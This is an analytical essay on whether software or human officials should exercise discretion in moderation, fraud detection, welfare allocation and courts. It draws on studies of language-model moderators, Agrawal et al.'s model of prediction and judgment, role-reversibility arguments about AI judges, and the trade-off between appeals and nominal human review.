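Police officers, judges and teachers often have to apply general rules to situations that nobody foresaw. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions are, in effect, the policy. If the police never fine drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the limit they enforce is higher than the posted one.

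*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) compares software with these officials. An official who meets a new kind of case can reconsider what the rule is for before deciding. A classifier applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with high confidence, and engineers can correct it only after it has made a mistake.

Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008, mothers protested because Facebook took action against their breastfeeding photographs, and the company made an exception. Its moderators then had to work out whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, or an older child. They could discuss the purpose of the exception before deciding. A nudity classifier would have removed or kept such a photograph according to its training, and might have treated thousands of others the same way before anyone retrained it.

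They argue that more training data would not fully solve this, because some combinations of circumstances are very rare and because culture changes. YouTube's software stopped some videos with "transgender" in the title from earning advertising money. When the creators removed only that word, the videos earned money normally.

Alkhatib and Bernstein also say that software would overturn their theory if it could reflect, before deciding, on what was new about a case and what its decision might lead to. It could then take over an official's role.

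### What the models of 2026 can read

Language models have weakened the contrast, because they can read a policy, its exceptions and a new post together before judging the post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the social network Bluesky's published policy, along with detailed rules from the company that supplies its automatic labels. They had judged 4,000 posts by hand for comparison. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22.

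With detailed written rules, the models flagged roughly half as many posts as they did with only a description of each category, and F1 rose by up to 25 per cent. This suggests that the models were applying the exceptions in the rules and not just reacting to offensive words.

A higher F1 does not make a model ready to remove posts by itself. Gemini 3.5 found 67 per cent of the violations, but 45 per cent of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's system found only 12 per cent of the violations and flagged nothing harmless. Gemini would be more useful for choosing posts for people to review, while the Bluesky system's lack of false alarms suits automatic removal. Fewer than 3 per cent of the random posts broke the rules, so all these percentages are based on a few dozen posts.

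*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) also tested models on Bluesky posts and found that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It covered only English posts that started a conversation, not whole threads. If the friendship in the invented example is visible only from earlier messages, these results don't show whether a model would recognise the slur as a greeting. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested reclaimed slurs directly, but on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it can't establish what current models can do.

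*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs people because "AI can only look backward" at past language. That describes how a model is trained, but moderators can also show it the current thread and last week's rulings when it judges a case. The argument is stronger for new slang that nobody has explained in writing, although a contract moderator in another country would also struggle to understand it.

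Software in 2026 can interpret some context, but it often lacks access to the relevant facts. A single camera cannot show that a suitcase's owner is buying coffee around the corner, and a bank's model may have no data showing that a customer is moving house. The bank could send an automated message asking the customer to confirm the move, but a thief who had taken over the account would also say yes.

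### Posts on which moderators disagree

People who know the context can still disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities over five years. In about one in seven cases, moderators made opposite decisions on the same post or comment. Accusations of trolling were especially common in disputed cases, probably because they depend on what the user intended.

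Bots took part in almost half of the disputes. In most of those, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore what the bot had removed. But the data end in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so those bots were mostly older, simple filters.

Language models available when the study appeared in January 2026 did worse on disputed cases than on others. However, the researchers counted the last moderator's decision as correct, so a model marked wrong may have agreed with an earlier moderator. When one moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had served 51 days longer on average. More experienced moderators may have better judgment, but accuracy scores on disputed cases still partly measure agreement with them.

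The same difficulty affects studies of public services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models to prioritise homeless people for help. The models, which are now old, were inconsistent when they had no explicit information about risk, and they predicted the real allocations poorly. Even a perfect prediction would have shown only that software could imitate caseworkers, not that the caseworkers had chosen fairly. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that models did not reproduce how child-welfare workers reason over time and in discussion with others. Practitioners still saw potential in using models to find important signals in long case files, which is a narrower task and easier to check.

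### Can software recognise a case that needs a new rule?

Alkhatib and Bernstein describe an official who not only reads a policy well but also notices when it doesn't settle the case.

There is some evidence that models both interpret and apply rules. When two of the models in Majumdar and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, one more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other more often cited the exceptions. People disagree about rules in a similar way. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. The study also did not test whether any model could identify a gap in the policy.

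Language models have often failed to act when given wide discretion. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the working files of imaginary public bodies, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems that needed attention, and the instructions were deliberately vague. The models read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In about a third of runs, they stated that they needed an instruction, which is arguably the right response from software with no authority. In half the runs, however, they wrote nothing and gave no such reason.

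Most of these models were small or old. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers added later, behaved differently. When asked to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing", it worked on at least one of the problems in 87 per cent of runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote something that contradicted the records. More capable models may therefore exercise discretion more readily, but someone would have to check the results.

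Engineers can also build part of an official's reflection into the system around the model. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies how to predict when a moderating model is likely to be wrong, so that the case can go to a person. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that retrieves similar past cases and uses their outcomes as votes on a new one. On comments from three Reddit communities, its precision was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 65 to 71 per cent for a model given only a few examples. Because the system needs no retraining, moderators could in principle rule once on a new kind of case and have that ruling apply to the next one. That would shorten the delay that worried Alkhatib and Bernstein, but people would still have to choose which rulings count as precedents.

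Clearer rules would also leave less to the model's judgment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law. One gives the model principles of interpretation like those that guide judges, and the other repeatedly rewrites ambiguous rules until models apply them more consistently. Both showed early promise. But a good rule needs more than consistency. A ban on all slurs would be easy to apply consistently, but it would still silence two friends who use them with each other.

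### Discretion moves to other people

Even full automation leaves people with discretion, often in unexpected places. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) starts from the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly. Strict rules governed almost everything in its factories except machine breakdowns, which nobody could predict. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained a great deal of power. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion in automated systems is similarly concentrated wherever the rules leave something uncertain.

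They apply this to a system for housing homeless people in Los Angeles, drawing on fieldwork by Virginia Eubanks. Applicants answered a standard survey, software ranked them by need, and a second program matched them with available homes. The city wanted an impartial process, but the agencies entering the answers interpreted them differently, and an applicant's attitude influenced some staff. Discretion had moved from the officials who once allocated homes to the people who filled in the forms.

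The same thing can happen in the three invented cases. A technician who draws a detection zone decides which suitcases matter, whoever selects the precedents decides which jokes are acceptable, and an analyst who marks an old payment as fraud influences how software treats the next customer. So choosing between software and people often means choosing between groups of people, some of whom have no training for the decisions they are making.

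Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest recording who entered the data, so that an organisation can look for systematic differences between the people entering it. They also propose that a judge make a forecast before seeing the software's, and that reasons be given for both forecasts if they differ widely. They present these as ideas to test, but the second would at least show how often the software changes a judge's mind.

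### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) draws the boundary between prediction, which estimates the facts, and judgment, which means working out how good or bad each possible result would be. In its example, a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is honest needs to know how much harm it would do by refusing an honest payment and by approving a fraudulent one.

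In the fraud-review experiments, a wrongly approved order cost the retailer far more than a wrongly refused one, so its best policy was to refuse any order with more than about a 21 per cent chance of fraud. If the two mistakes are equally bad for a rent deposit, because an honest customer may lose the flat, the bank should refuse the payment only if the chance of fraud is above 50 per cent. Given the same prediction of a 30 per cent chance of fraud, the retailer should refuse the order but the bank should release the deposit.

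Their mathematical model shows what such judgment is worth. A decision-maker can take a safe action with a known value, *S*, or a risky one whose value is either high, *R*, or low, *r*. The chance that it is high is *v*. Without working out which applies, the decision-maker can expect the risky action to yield:

*vR* + (1 − *v*)*r*

Suppose that *R* is 10, *S* is 6, *r* is 0 and *v* is one half. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so the safe action, at 6, is better. Someone who first works out the true value can take the risky action when it is worth 10 and the safe one otherwise:

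*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S* = 8

Judgment is therefore worth 2 in this example, minus the loss from the time it takes. Prediction helps by identifying which situation to think about. But if nobody works out the values, even a perfect prediction is worthless here, because the safe action is still the best guess in every situation.

The model implies that software can handle common situations, because someone has already worked out what to do, and situations too unusual to predict, because the best available choice is a standard safe action. People are most useful for the situations in between, which contradicts the usual advice to send the hardest cases to a person. The argument is convincing when the person has no more information than the software, as with two blurred photographs. But a person can often learn more by phoning a customer with very unusual circumstances and letting them explain.

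Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could value outcomes, which made more sense in 2019. A current language model can compare the loss of a flat with the loss of a deposit and give sensible reasons. But the bank, the customer and the landlord may value these losses differently, and no dataset shows whose values should prevail. People should stay involved because somebody must have the authority to choose, even though software can reason about the harms. Once people have chosen, software can apply their valuation to millions of payments.

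An organisation may still delegate more than it should. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. This can be efficient for the bank if judgment takes time, but the customer bears some of the consequences.

### Should the boundary follow ability?

Many people would let software take over each judgment as soon as it does better than a person. The best argument for this is that a worse decision-maker does more harm. If analysts wrongly blocked four in every 100 honest payments and software blocked one, keeping the analysts would mean blocking three more honest payments in every 100, and the customers affected would gain little from knowing that a person had made the mistake.

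Human judgment may also be simpler than its defenders assume. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses findings that short decision trees using only a few facts can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly follow a simple rule anyway, using a published rule instead would at least let people inspect how the decisions are made.

However, accurate predictions of judges' decisions show only that a model can imitate the judges, including any prejudice they have. The model could also fit nearly all cases but miss the few in which a judge noticed something unusual. The same article gives this as a reason to let people override an algorithm when its data contain errors or the case is exceptional.

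A more basic problem is that ability has a clear meaning only when an answer can be checked. The argument applies well to spotting a suitcase or recognising a pattern of fraud, and increasingly to reading the context of a post. But deciding how many needless evacuations are acceptable has no checkable answer, so it is unclear what it would mean for software to be better at it than the public.

### Decisions that need an accountable person

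Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, accept that machines may become more accurate than people. They expect the argument that humans catch errors to "wear thin as technology evolves", so they defend human judgment by arguing that, in a democracy, those who make decisions should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. Jurors, for example, know that they could one day be defendants. Because software can't be a defendant, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

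A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. On this view, mercy has to come from someone who could have been in the defendant's place, so software that reduced a sentence because a defendant was ill or sorry would not be showing mercy.

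Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the exchange of roles matters because it serves other aims, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, strict public control of the software might also discourage careless or oppressive decisions. This reply is less persuasive to someone who values being judged by an equal for its own sake.

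Human reviewers often fall short of the ideal too. A contractor who moderates a community's posts from another country may never use that community, and a well-paid official may never need the benefit they refuse. The argument is therefore strongest for criminal trials and weakest for bag alerts, where nobody is judging the traveller.

*AllotNet* (2026) applies a practical version of this position in a system for allocating humanitarian aid. Software may rank people and build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person sets the ranking weights, can veto the results, and must be available to answer "why?". The rule allows fast automation where a mistake would lead to a wasted trip, but not where it would deprive someone of aid. But a ranking can become a rejection if resources run out. If there are 500 food parcels and staff never look past the 500th name, the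 family ranked 900th gets nothing, even though the software formally rejected nobody.

People also care about how a decision-maker treats them. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants valued AI's speed and scale and thought it suitable for straightforward decisions, but were more doubtful when ethics played a large part. Opinions may have changed now that so many people use chatbots. Even if people are comfortable with a chatbot's answer, though, they may not be able to hold anyone responsible for it.

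### Weak review or strong appeals?

A third position is that a reviewer who only approves the software's decisions is worse than no reviewer. The review uses up staff time and makes the system look safer than it is, as Green argued about oversight policies. If the system were openly automated and had a good appeals process, staff could spend that time on people who have something to add. Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend that whoever hears an appeal be independent of the original decision. They also suggest compensating people for lost income and showing them the past cases that the software treated as similar, so they can explain why theirs is different.

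Analysts could correct more mistakes by reviewing appeals than by briefly checking every blocked payment, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments, 500 of them legitimate. If analysts spend a minute on each and catch 5 per cent of the mistakes, they release 25 legitimate payments in about 167 hours. In the same time, they could spend 20 minutes on each of 500 appeals. If 300 of those appeals concerned legitimate payments and analysts recognised 90 per cent of them, they would release 270 legitimate payments.

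The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. If only 3 per cent of the honest customers appealed, analysts would release 13 or 14 payments, fewer than with the weak review. In this example, appeals do better than the weak review once about 28 of the 500 people appeal. YouTube's low appeal rate in 2020 and Michigan's unread fraud notices show that an organisation can't assume enough people will appeal. It would have to tell people about the decision promptly, give the reason and make it easy to reply.

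Appeals also come too late for some harms, since an apology can't undo a police search at gunpoint. Pääkkönen and colleagues add that appeals aimed at the algorithm's mistakes may overlook the people around it. A homeless applicant could confirm that the software calculated a score correctly and never learn that a caseworker had recorded an answer unfairly.

The comparison also leaves out a better alternative, careful review. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the wrongful blocks, they would release 300 payments, whether or not anyone complained, but each review would take more than a minute. A strong appeals process is a good replacement for nominal review where staff can undo the action quickly, as with most posts and payments. Where they can't, the organisation has to pay for careful review or give up the automatic action.

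### When nobody should deploy the system

Sometimes improving the model or the reviewer does not address the main problem. In Los Angeles, the housing software depended on a database of homeless people that included private information about drug use and sexual behaviour. Eubanks argued that the database had become a way to watch and punish them. More accurate rankings would not have ended the surveillance or created more homes. An appeal might have moved one applicant up the list, but it would have moved someone else down.

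An organisation should probably first ask whether a category is worth detecting and whether the data needed are acceptable to collect. It also has reason to refuse a system if nobody can check its answers, its mistakes do lasting harm, and nobody can explain the result to the person affected. Keeping an official in the process would not fix those problems, as the unexplained risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

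Refusing to deploy software also has drawbacks. Before the new system, homeless people in Los Angeles faced a complicated application process and long waits. Human discretion can also be prejudiced. In the British control rooms, operators disproportionately watched young and black people for no obvious reason. Anyone deciding whether to reject a system should compare it with the process that would remain, as Amsterdam did when it compared its welfare model with its own caseworkers.

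A city doesn't have to make the same choice for the whole system. It could drop the questions about sexual behaviour and keep a simple waiting list, or use software to find empty homes but not to rank people. Someone would still have to decide who waits when there are too few homes.
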